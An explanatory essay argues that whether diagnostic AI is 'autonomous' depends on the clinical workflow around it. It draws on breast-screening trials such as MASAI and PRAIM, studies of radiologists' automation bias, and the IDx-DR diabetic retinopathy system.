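# Autonomy in Diagnostic AI as a Property of the Clinical Workflow

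## What diagnostic software produces and what "assistive" and "autonomous" describe

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a recording of a patient's body, most often an image, and returns a finding about disease. Developers usually train it on large collections of images labelled with diagnoses. Hospitals and screening programmes use it on images such as mammograms, photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions.

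People who make, regulate and study diagnostic software commonly sort it into two kinds. An "assistive" product helps a clinician who reads the case and decides the result, while an "autonomous" product supplies the result itself. The same program can be either, although both words sound like descriptions of the software. For example, a program that assists in a clinic where a radiologist reads every X-ray would be autonomous in one that sends out its "normal" result directly as the report. On this view, autonomy is a property of the clinical workflow, the whole sequence from taking the image to acting on the result, including who reads what and when. Some of what matters may still belong to the software, and finding out which parts do requires examining that sequence.

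### One X-ray, from image to follow-up

Suppose a man has had a cough for several weeks and his general practitioner orders a chest X-ray. The numbers below are invented, but the order of the steps is typical.

| Step | What happens to this X-ray | Software or clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A radiographer takes the X-ray and sends it to the software | Clinic |
| Score | The software computes a number between 0 and 1 that rises with signs of disease; here it is 0.12 | Software |
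| Operating threshold | The software compares 0.12 with a cut-off of 0.20 | Software, at a value that people chose |
| Output | The software returns "normal" | Software |
| Reader | A radiologist looks at the X-ray, or nobody does | Clinic |
| Report | A radiologist writes the result, or the output goes out as the result | Clinic |
| Action | The general practitioner reassures the patient, or orders a CT scan | Clinic |
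| Follow-up | The practice checks later whether the cough has gone, or leaves it to the patient to come back | Clinic |

The software performs two of the eight steps and part of a third. Its score tends to be higher for images that resemble the diseased ones in the training set, but it is not necessarily a probability of disease. Somebody has to choose the operating threshold, the score at which the output switches from "normal" to "refer". The manufacturer may fix the threshold or let the buyer adjust it within limits. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.10 would change the output for this man's X-ray to "refer" without any change to the trained model.

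Two clinics can run this product at the same threshold and get the same output for the same X-ray, but use it differently. In one, a radiologist reads the X-ray with the output on the screen and writes the report. This use is assistive because a clinician reads the case and decides the result, with the software's output as one input. In the other, "normal" goes to the general practitioner as the result, and no clinician looks at the image. This use is autonomous because the workflow closes at least some cases without a clinician reading them. An engineer who inspected only the program could not tell which clinic it came from.

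### What the accuracy figures measure

Whether a clinic can safely close cases unread depends heavily on how often "normal" outputs are wrong, which depends on both the software and prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a prevalence of 1%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the software flags; at 90%, it flags 9 and misses 1. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the software calls normal; at 80%, it calls 792 of the 990 normal and falsely flags the other 198. Negative predictive value is the share of "normal" outputs that are right, here 792 of 793, or 99.9%.

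Install the same software, at the same threshold, in a hospital chest clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. Even if sensitivity and specificity hold steady, it now misses 20 people and correctly clears 640, and the negative predictive value drops to 640 out of 660, or 97%. One "normal" in 793 was wrong in the first setting. In the second, one in 33 is wrong. The general relation is:

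negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

High values can also flatter. At 1% prevalence, a rubber stamp that printed "normal" on every X-ray would be right 99% of the time, so the software's 99.9% is an improvement on 99%, and not on zero. (It is still a real improvement: one missed patient instead of ten.)

Prevalence varies in practice. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), a British report based on interviews across the health sector, warns that disease prevalence, ethnicity and socioeconomic factors may differ between regions of the UK, and says developers and regulators should watch for differences in accuracy between groups of patients. Sensitivity and specificity change somewhat less between settings than negative predictive value does, but they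 are not constant. A different scanner, or a larger share of early and faint disease, can lower sensitivity even when the software is unchanged.

The workflow then determines the consequences of each error. In the clinic where a radiologist reads every X-ray, the radiologist may still catch the one missed patient in 1,000, provided they examine the image and don't simply accept the output. In the clinic that closes normal cases unread, the next chance to catch the error is the patient's follow-up, if there is one. The 198 false alarms add to the radiologist's reading time if a radiologist reads all the flagged X-rays, but lead to 198 CT scans if flagged patients go directly to CT.

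### What decides whether a use is autonomous

For any particular clinic the answer turns on who reviews the case, who receives the report and what happens to uncertain results.

Review here means that a clinician looks at the image before the result is final and can change the result. An article on EU data-protection law, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right...*, describes a tool that sorts pictures of skin lesions into benign and malignant ones. Before diagnosing, the health professional looks at the picture as well as the tool's classification. Without the picture, or the time to look at it, the professional would only be approving a label.

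The recipient matters because not everyone who gets a report can review it. A radiologist who sees the output next to the image can overrule it. A general practitioner who gets one line of text usually cannot, and neither can a patient or an appointment system. An output that the manufacturer words as a suggestion can therefore become the final result when nobody who receives it is able to check it.

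Sometimes the software has no clear finding. Some scores fall close to the threshold, and some images are too dark, blurred or badly positioned for a finding, which a well-designed program reports as ungradable. The clinic can pass these cases to a specialist, repeat the image, refer the patient for a full examination or let the case lapse. The clinic's rule determines how many cases go unread and whether they include the difficult ones.

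The same algorithm can be autonomous for some patients and assistive for others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes an arrangement in which one algorithm acts autonomously for a subset of patients and supports clinicians with the rest, according to delegation criteria that people define in advance. This proposal makes much more sense if "autonomous" describes a use of the algorithm, and often only a share of the cases within that use, than if it describes a fixed trait of the algorithm.

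### The comparison with defibrillators

The automated external defibrillator, a simpler machine, shows how a single label can conflate separate functions. A bystander can use it on someone in cardiac arrest. It analyses the heart rhythm through pads on the chest and delivers an electric shock if the rhythm requires one.

These devices come in semi-automatic and fully automatic models. St John, the New Zealand ambulance and first-aid organisation, explains that a semi-automatic model prompts the rescuer to press a button to give the shock, while a fully automatic model has no shock button and gives the shock itself. Both models determine whether the patient needs a shock. ProTrainings' *Mediana AED Automatic or Semi-automatic*, a training page about one such device, also describes the two versions as performing the same analysis.

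The rhythm analysis is equally automatic in both models. St John says the button on the semi-automatic model allows time for people to stand back from the patient. The rescuer checks for bystanders and doesn't need to be able to read a heart rhythm, so the human step guards against shocking a bystander rather than against a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a clinic that uses diagnostic software may have a person click "send" on every report without that person ever having looked at an image.

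The comparison is imperfect because a defibrillator's model or configuration determines who triggers the shock, so the difference is at least partly in the machine. The two clinics reading chest X-rays used identical software and differed only in the arrangements around it, which makes the diagnostic case a clearer example of autonomy as a property of the workflow.

### Where the idea comes from

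Engineers and psychologists who study automation worked out most of this before anyone applied it to medical AI. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Within one system, designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The two defibrillators automate analysis and action selection to the same degree but differ in how far they automate carrying the action out. In the X-ray example, a radiographer acquires the image and the software analyses it at both clinics, but the clinics differ in who selects the decision.

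Parasuraman and his co-authors also held that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination from the operator. They therefore made its effects on human performance their main test of how far to automate a function, ahead of the automation's reliability and the harm its errors could cause. A designer cannot determine those effects from the machine alone, because they also depend on who is using it and for what task.

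The bluntest argument against treating autonomy as a trait of the machine came from military research. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, dealt mainly with drones and other unmanned vehicles in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It rejected the view of autonomy as "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation" and described it as a capability of the larger system of people and machines. It also recommended that the Defense Department stop using "levels of autonomy", because a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people can delegate some to the computer while keeping others. A vehicle can therefore operate at several levels at once. The board traced part of the problem to popular versions of earlier work by Sheridan, who co-developed the 2000 model. Readers had taken these to mean that a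 machine operates at a single level throughout.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took up the board's findings and added a distinction useful for medicine. "Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA did not fully use early Mars rovers' capabilities for autonomous action because failure would have been so expensive. Instead, a large team of engineers directed the rovers closely. The opposite mistake, which the article calls over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A hospital can make either mistake with the same software. It can have radiologists reread thousands of X-rays that the software sorts reliably, or it can let X-rays that the software sorts unreliably go unread.

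That distinction also helps answer the most obvious objection, which is that some software is built to work alone and some is not. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Channa, Wolf and Abramoff, defines autonomous algorithms as those that "can make clinical decisions without human oversight", so it applies the adjective to the algorithm. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 on medical electrical equipment also defines the degree of autonomy by the properties and capabilities of the equipment or system, although it separates the generating, selecting, executing and monitoring of options, much as Parasuraman and his co-authors separated functions.

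These definitions describe something real, but it is closer to self-sufficiency than to self-directedness. A program that cannot recognise an unusable photograph, for example, is a poor candidate for working alone in any clinic. Even self-sufficiency depends on the setting, as the two negative predictive values showed. Self-directedness comes from the people who decide what the software may do without them. Bradshaw and colleagues go further and deny that autonomy is a discrete property, treating the word as an idealised description of how machine, work and situation interact. It is enough here to make the weaker claim that people cannot tell from what the software can do whether a clinician will read the next case.

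Other writing on medical technology partly supports treating autonomy as a property of the workflow. The National Engineering Policy Centre says that the autonomy of AI techniques depends on how people apply them to decision-making. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy along four dimensions so that a single label does not hide important differences. One dimension is how far the workflow can proceed without continuous input. Even the American Medical Association's categories of assistive, augmentative and autonomous, set out in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, classify services and procedures, not products.

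Bitterman and colleagues (2020) tied autonomy in medical AI to intended use, the purpose, users and setting for which a manufacturer offers a device and a regulator authorises it. According to a Harvard summary of their proposal, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a critical part of assessing a system's risk is the extent to which developers and users intend it to be deployed autonomously. This makes autonomy a property of the planned deployment rather than of the code. Actual use can still differ from the plan. A hospital that is short of radiologists may stop reading the X-rays that a product sold as a reading aid labels "normal", even though the software has not changed.

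## Whether a clinician reads the case, and how closely, in breast screening

Breast screening programmes decide in advance how many radiologists will read each case, so they are a good place to examine the reader's role in the workflow. In much of Europe, a radiographer takes two X-ray views of each breast and two radiologists read the four images. If they disagree or are unsure, a consensus meeting or a senior colleague decides whether to recall the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

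The second reading catches additional cancers. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian analysis, one of the two radiologists had scored the case as negative for 23% of the cancers found at screening. In Denmark, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader alone and 73.9% for double reading, counting cancers that came to light within 24 months. But double reading also takes many hours of work by radiologists, who are in short supply, and more than 99% of the women screened do not have cancer. Most proposals for software in screening aim to find more cancers in those hours, or the same number in fewer.

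### Where software can go in a double-reading programme

Software can have at least six roles in a breast screening programme. They differ in how many radiologists still look at each mammogram and in who can overrule the software's output.

| Place of the software | Radiologists who read the mammogram | Who can overrule "normal" | Who can overrule a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks shown during reading | Two | Either reader | Either reader |
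| Alert after reading | Two | Either reader | The reader who gets the alert |
| Extra reader | Two | Nobody needs to, because the radiologists' decision stands | An arbitrator who looks at the images |
| Replacement second reader | One | The remaining reader | A consensus meeting |
| Sorting into single or double reading | One or two, depending on the score | The single reader | The two readers or a consensus meeting |
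| Closing normal cases unread | None for "normal" cases, two for the rest | Nobody, before the result goes out | The two readers |

Marking the image is the oldest of these uses. Earlier marking software led to more recalls and biopsies without finding more cancers, as Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) note in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. Newer programs seem to do better. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, covers the AI-STREAM study in Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists in the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly.

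Ng and colleagues themselves tried software as an extra reader at four sites in Hungary. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing any output. If they decided against recall but the software flagged the case, a further radiologist looked at the images and made the final decision. In routine use this happened to 1,186 of 15,953 mammograms. The arbitrators recalled 48 of those women, and 11 had cancer, which added 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Software has very little power in this position, since it can neither clear a woman nor recall her. It also adds to the radiologists' work. The arbitrators dismissed 96% of the flags, and with only two to nine months of follow-up nobody could say whether some of those women had cancer too. (Several of the study's authors worked for the manufacturer, Kheiron.)

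The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested software as a replacement for the second reader. Two radiologists and a program from the company Lunit each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women without knowing the others' conclusions, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus meeting. This let the researchers work out what each combination of readers would have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus software detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.00 to 1.09.

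That result depended heavily on the consensus meeting. Diagnostic Imaging (2023) reported that one radiologist plus software flagged more mammograms than two radiologists did, but that recalls were 4% lower after the meeting considered the flagged cases. Karin Dembrower, the lead author, estimated that replacing one radiologist with software would save 100,000 readings per 100,000 women and add 1,562 consensus discussions. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, the Karolinska Institute fully replaced one of the two radiologists in 2023. A radiologist still looks at every mammogram under this arrangement, but there is no second radiologist to catch a cancer that both the first and the software miss.

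MASAI, another Swedish trial, used software to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The program, Transpara, scored mammograms from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The readers could see the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on the program's marks after finishing their own reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, compared 53,043 women randomly assigned to this arrangement with 52,872 assigned to ordinary double reading. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. The software group required 44.2% fewer readings and had no significant increase in recalls.

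Fewer readings could still have let cancers through unnoticed. MASAI's latest results, from January 2026, address this by counting interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just within the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set beforehand for an acceptable result, but the trial did not establish that interval cancers fell. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is the strongest evidence so far that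 a programme can safely drop the second reading for most women, at least in a setting like southern Sweden with mostly experienced radiologists.

A radiologist read every mammogram in these studies. ScreenTrustCAD's design also made it possible to calculate how many cancers would have been detected if software had been the only initial reader and no radiologist had read the mammograms it did not flag. The ratio of cancers detected was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04). PRAIM, a German study, allows a more detailed look at this possibility.

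### PRAIM and the choice of viewer

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened in Germany's programme between July 2021 and February 2023, at 12 sites with 119 radiologists. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company that also monitored the software's outputs during the study and employed some of the authors.

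Vara's software assessed every examination with two kinds of model. Models tuned for high sensitivity picked out the least suspicious examinations and tagged them "normal" in the worklist before anyone opened the images. Models tuned for high specificity picked out the most suspicious examinations for what the company calls a safety net. The radiologist first read these without help. If the radiologist judged the case unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region outlined, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert. The remaining examinations carried no tag and set off no alert.

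The AI's output appeared only in Vara's own viewer. Radiologists could choose either that viewer or their usual one for each case, and those using their usual viewer saw no AI output, even if the colleague reading the same mammogram did. The researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had submitted the report through Vara's viewer. That gave 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers had used Vara's viewer, so the comparison is often between pairs in which one radiologist had AI support and pairs in which neither did.

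After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. The benefit to women is therefore less certain than the 17.6% increase suggests, and the authors say it will take two to three years of follow-up to determine.

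The safety net covered 3,959 examinations in the AI group. In 2,233 of them, radiologists first called the case unsuspicious and then saw an alert. They accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. A second radiologist also read each case and might have flagged some of these cancers without the alert, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect a little when they write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204.

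Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. This advantage of about 8% was well below the adjusted one, and it understated the software's usefulness because the AI group had a larger share of easy cases. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, which listed them separately, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together until an update during the study, and because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had made annotations in the same program. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged "normal", compared with 53.3% in the control group, and nearly all the cancers were among examinations without the tag.

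To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be read in Vara's viewer, given its tag and the pair of radiologists, and gave the most weight to examinations that could plausibly have been read in either viewer. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 and the control group 38.4, which made the AI group's rate 16% higher. After adjustment, it was 2.5% lower. The rate probably changed because radiologists who recalled more women also used the viewer more. Easy cases cannot explain the change, since they would have lowered the AI group's unadjusted rate. The researchers also tested the method with a pretend intervention and correctly found no effect, and MASAI's randomised results show a change in detection in the same direction. Still, the exact size of PRAIM's effects depends on the adjustment having captured the main reasons for choosing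 a viewer.

### What would happen if nobody read the tagged cases

The software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, 56.7% of the total. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the tag had been the final result in the AI group, with no radiologist reading those examinations. The table gives adjusted rates per 1,000 women, with the change from the control group in brackets.

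| | Control group | AI group, everything read | AI group, tagged cases closed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 5.7 | 6.7 (+17.6%) | 6.7 (+16.7%) |
| Recalls | 38.3 | 37.4 (−2.5%) | 32.6 (−15.0%) |
| Consensus meetings | 111.1 | 112.7 (+1.4%) | 89.5 (−19.4%) |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of leaving more than half of the mammograms unread by radiologists, and detection is slightly lower when they are unread. In unadjusted numbers, the programme would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, but it would also have avoided recalling 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. The 16.7% gain in detection over the control group has to come from the other 40% of the AI group's examinations, where the safety net operates. A programme can have a safety net and still have radiologists read every examination.

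The trade may nonetheless be a good one. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged examinations:

45 ÷ 262,055 = 0.17 per 1,000, or one in about 5,800.

Among untagged examinations they found 2,836 cancers in 199,763, or 14.2 per 1,000, more than 80 times the rate among tagged examinations. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report a rate close to that of the tagged examinations for the lowest-risk group in the MASAI trial. Their interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, lists six cancers among 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7, or 0.2 per 1,000.

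However, the 45 cancers are only those that radiologists found, and the true number may be much higher. The researchers counted a cancer when a biopsy or operation confirmed it, and women normally had a biopsy only after being recalled. If the software tagged a mammogram as normal and both radiologists agreed, nobody investigated further. The researchers allowed at least 200 days for diagnoses to enter the records, which is too short to collect the interval cancers that would reveal what the software and radiologists had both missed.

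A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that 1,000 tagged examinations contain *m* visible cancers and that radiologists find a share *d* of them. PRAIM observed only the product:

*m* × *d* = 0.17 per 1,000.

If *m* is 0.2, radiologists found 85% of the cancers. If *m* is 0.85, they found 20%, and the other 80% of women with tagged cancers were falsely reassured. PRAIM's data are consistent with both values of *m* and with any value between them.

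Cancers that everyone missed do not invalidate the hypothetical scenario as a comparison with current practice, because radiologists would have overlooked them anyway. The 20 lost cancers are a fair estimate of what the programme would lose by dropping the readings as radiologists actually did them, but a poor guide to what careful readings would have found. If radiologists had only glanced at the tagged images and always agreed with the tag, they would have found no cancers, and the same calculation would have shown that no cancers would be lost by closing those cases unread.

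The scenario also leaves out radiologists' review of reported symptoms. In MASAI, women could be recalled because they had reported a symptom such as a lump, and Lång and colleagues counted 114 such recalls among the 440 in the single-reading group. Software that analyses only the mammogram does not take these reports into account, so a programme that closed low-scoring cases unread would need someone else to review the symptom reports.

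### When a review is real

In PRAIM's AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those under the safety net. Radiologists who spent 16 seconds on four images may have been just approving the tag rather than reviewing the case.

A review is real to the extent that the reader would change the result if the images contradicted the software's output, and nominal if the reader would never change it. Most reading falls between the two. For example, a radiologist may check carefully for large masses but pass too quickly over faint calcifications. The important quantity for patients is *d*, the share of the software's misses that the reader catches. It can't be determined from a signature on the report or from the fact that somebody opened the images.

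Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it, is the main reason to worry that *d* could be low. The best-known experiment on mammograms is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

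In a smaller experiment on chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues also measured how the same radiologists read without help (*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, 2023). Six radiologists judged 90 X-rays four times, once unaided and three times with sham AI results, of which 12 were wrong. When the sham result failed to flag an abnormality, the radiologists missed it in 33.0% of readings, compared with 2.7% when they read the same X-rays unaided. The rate was 26.7% when they believed the AI result would not be kept on file, and 20.7% when the sham AI outlined the regions it marked as suspicious. Only four X-rays tested this kind of error, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between aided and unaided reading is large enough to take seriously.

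Neither experiment gives a value of *d* for a screening programme. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than PRAIM's tag appears to have been. It is unclear whether *d* would be higher or lower in screening. Readers have a chance to notice that software is unreliable when it errs often, but they have good reason to stop checking a tag that is almost always right.

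Radiologists in the screening trials certainly did not accept everything. They rejected just over half of PRAIM's alerts. In MASAI they had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of them. They may even have been too sceptical. A follow-up to ScreenTrustCAD found that radiologists relied on flags from the software differently than on flags from colleagues, and its authors thought that this could have reduced the benefit of the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

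But all of these are disagreements with a flag. A flag marks a place in the image that the clinician has to make a decision about, while a "normal" tag lets the clinician simply move on. Someone who disagrees with half of the alerts may still pass the tagged cases with little scrutiny, so the rejection rate for alerts is weak evidence of how closely those cases are read.

PRAIM's counts offer limited and conflicting evidence about how radiologists treated tagged cases. In the AI group, 5.2% of tagged examinations went to a consensus meeting, compared with 5.1% in the control group, where neither reader had submitted a report through Vara's viewer. This suggests that radiologists who saw the tag did not simply defer to it, although in much of the AI group the other reader, working without the tag, could have sent the case to the meeting. The detection rates are less reassuring, since radiologists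 found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI group (20 in 154,891) and 0.23 in the control group (25 in 107,164).

Automation bias could explain that gap, but so could chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged mammogram may also have switched to the other viewer for a better look, which could have led to the cancer being counted in the control group.

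### Quick reading as a sensible use of time

There is a good argument that radiologists should read low-risk cases faster. Each tagged examination in PRAIM had two readings, so radiologists made about 11,600 readings for each cancer they found in that group. At the recorded mean of 39 seconds per reading, which a few slow readings pull well above the median, that is roughly 126 hours of work per cancer. For untagged examinations, at a mean of 67 seconds, it is about two hours and 40 minutes. These are estimates, since the study recorded times only in Vara's viewer, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference. An extra hour of radiologists' attention would almost certainly find more cancers among the untagged cases.

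The same reasoning applies to how readily a radiologist should recall. Imagine a faint shadow that is 20 times as common in breasts with cancer as in healthy ones. At 0.17 cancers per 1,000, a woman with this shadow has about a 0.3% chance of cancer. At 14.2 per 1,000 her chance is about 22%. A radiologist who recalls the second woman and not the first is using the score correctly. (The example assumes that the software has not already taken the shadow into account. If it has, the two chances are closer together or further apart than this, depending on how it weighed the shadow.)

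In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's scores to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected fewer false alarms among low scores and fewer missed cancers among high ones, and the later results are consistent with that. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on software that proves safe, so good results in the first two years do not guarantee good results in the tenth.

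A short reading time could therefore mean either a real review or a nominal one. We cannot tell which from the PRAIM data, even roughly, because the researchers had no way to record reading times in the control group. Mammograms that the software finds easy are probably easy for radiologists too, and radiologists might have read them in 16 seconds without any tag.

Programmes could find out more by randomly hiding the tag. If radiologists read similar mammograms just as fast and find just as many cancers without it, the tag is not making them careless. To detect a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 cancers found per 1,000, a trial would need about 235,000 tagged examinations in each arm, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. PRAIM had 262,055 tagged examinations in total.

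Follow-up is slower but needs no new trial. A programme can count the interval cancers among women whose mammograms were tagged and then have radiologists review the earlier images. The review is needed because many interval cancers were not visible at screening. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A careful reading could have caught these cancers. Adding such cancers to those radiologists found at screening would give an estimate of both *m* and *d*.

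Neither method is much use for assessing an individual radiologist. At PRAIM's rates, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would find a cancer in a tagged case about once every two years, far too rarely to tell a careful reader from a careless one. The programme could instead plant old mammograms with known cancers in the worklist under a "normal" tag, and count how many of the cancers each radiologist finds with the tag visible and with it hidden. Viewing records would help interpret the result, for example by showing whether the radiologist enlarged any images or spent more time on dense breasts, which are harder to read. But planted cases would take up some reading time, and radiologists who knew about them might read every tagged case more carefully during the test.

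## Who receives the report in diabetic eye screening

In the breast programmes, the software's output went to radiologists, who could open the mammogram and disagree. In diabetic eye screening, software often analyses photographs of the retina in a general practice and sends its finding to a doctor or nurse who manages the patient's diabetes but may never have learned to read such photographs.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. It causes few symptoms until sight begins to fail, and treatment works best before then, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. Fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018). Most patients can avoid a separate appointment if their retinas are photographed where they already go for diabetes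 care, but a person or software still has to interpret the photographs.

An eye specialist could check the finding against the photographs, as a radiologist can with an X-ray, but the ability to do so depends more on training than on job title. In Singapore, family physicians have assessed patients for retinopathy themselves. *Cost-effectiveness of a National Telemedicine Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Singapore*, by Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, compares that arrangement with a newer one in which technicians assess patients remotely.

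### IDx-DR, from photograph to referral

The best-documented product of this kind is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for types of device with no predecessor on the market. Abràmoff and colleagues call it the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. They describe autonomy as "a use case that removes the requirement for review by human experts", so even the developers treat autonomy as a way of using the system.

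The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page reproduces, describes the intended workflow. The patient is an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A member of the practice staff takes two photographs of each eye with the Topcon NW400 camera. One centres on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The operators in the FDA trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

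A program on the practice's computer sends the four photographs to a server, where one algorithm checks their quality within seconds. If they are poor, the operator retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A second, diagnostic algorithm then runs separate detectors for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines their outputs into a single result for the patient.

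If the photographs are good enough, the doctor receives one of two messages, which Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* gives as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". Each message includes the next step, so the doctor can follow it without knowing what a damaged retina looks like.

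In its warnings for the product, the FDA says that physicians should review the results and advise patients about referral. The result they review is one line of text. A physician reading it can catch a result filed under the wrong patient, or refer someone who complains of blurred vision despite a negative result, but can't detect a haemorrhage that the software overlooked.

### Which errors reach someone who can correct them

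IDx, which developed the system, tested it at ten primary care sites. At the same visit, professional photographers took wider images of each participant's eyes and scans that measured retinal thickness. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. Of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 819 had both an expert grade and a result from the software.

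| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Who examines the eye next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | An eye specialist, after referral |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | Possibly nobody before the next screening |

Sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198) and specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621). The 65 false alarms go to a specialist who examines the eye, which is why Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a wrong referral will not lead to unnecessary treatment. The 25 misses go back to the primary care doctor, who has no way to recognise them. The software alone decides about the referral in both cases, but a specialist takes over only after a false alarm.

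About one negative result in 23 was wrong. That rate is somewhat higher than an ordinary practice would see, because IDx recruited some patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of disease. Among the 500 participants who joined in the usual way, 97 had more than mild retinopathy, a prevalence of 19%. At that prevalence, and with the researchers' sensitivity and specificity corrected for the extra recruitment, about one negative result in 30 would be wrong.

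The FDA gave two reasons for accepting this risk. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can still find it, and patients should still see an eye specialist as usual for other conditions. The first reason is fairly strong. The software flagged every participant in the more severe grades of retinopathy, including all 16 with the proliferative form, in which fragile new vessels grow. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina, missing 3 of the 19 cases that showed on a scan. The second reason is weaker, because the main argument for putting the software in primary care is that many patients don't go to the specialist appointments that could catch what it misses.

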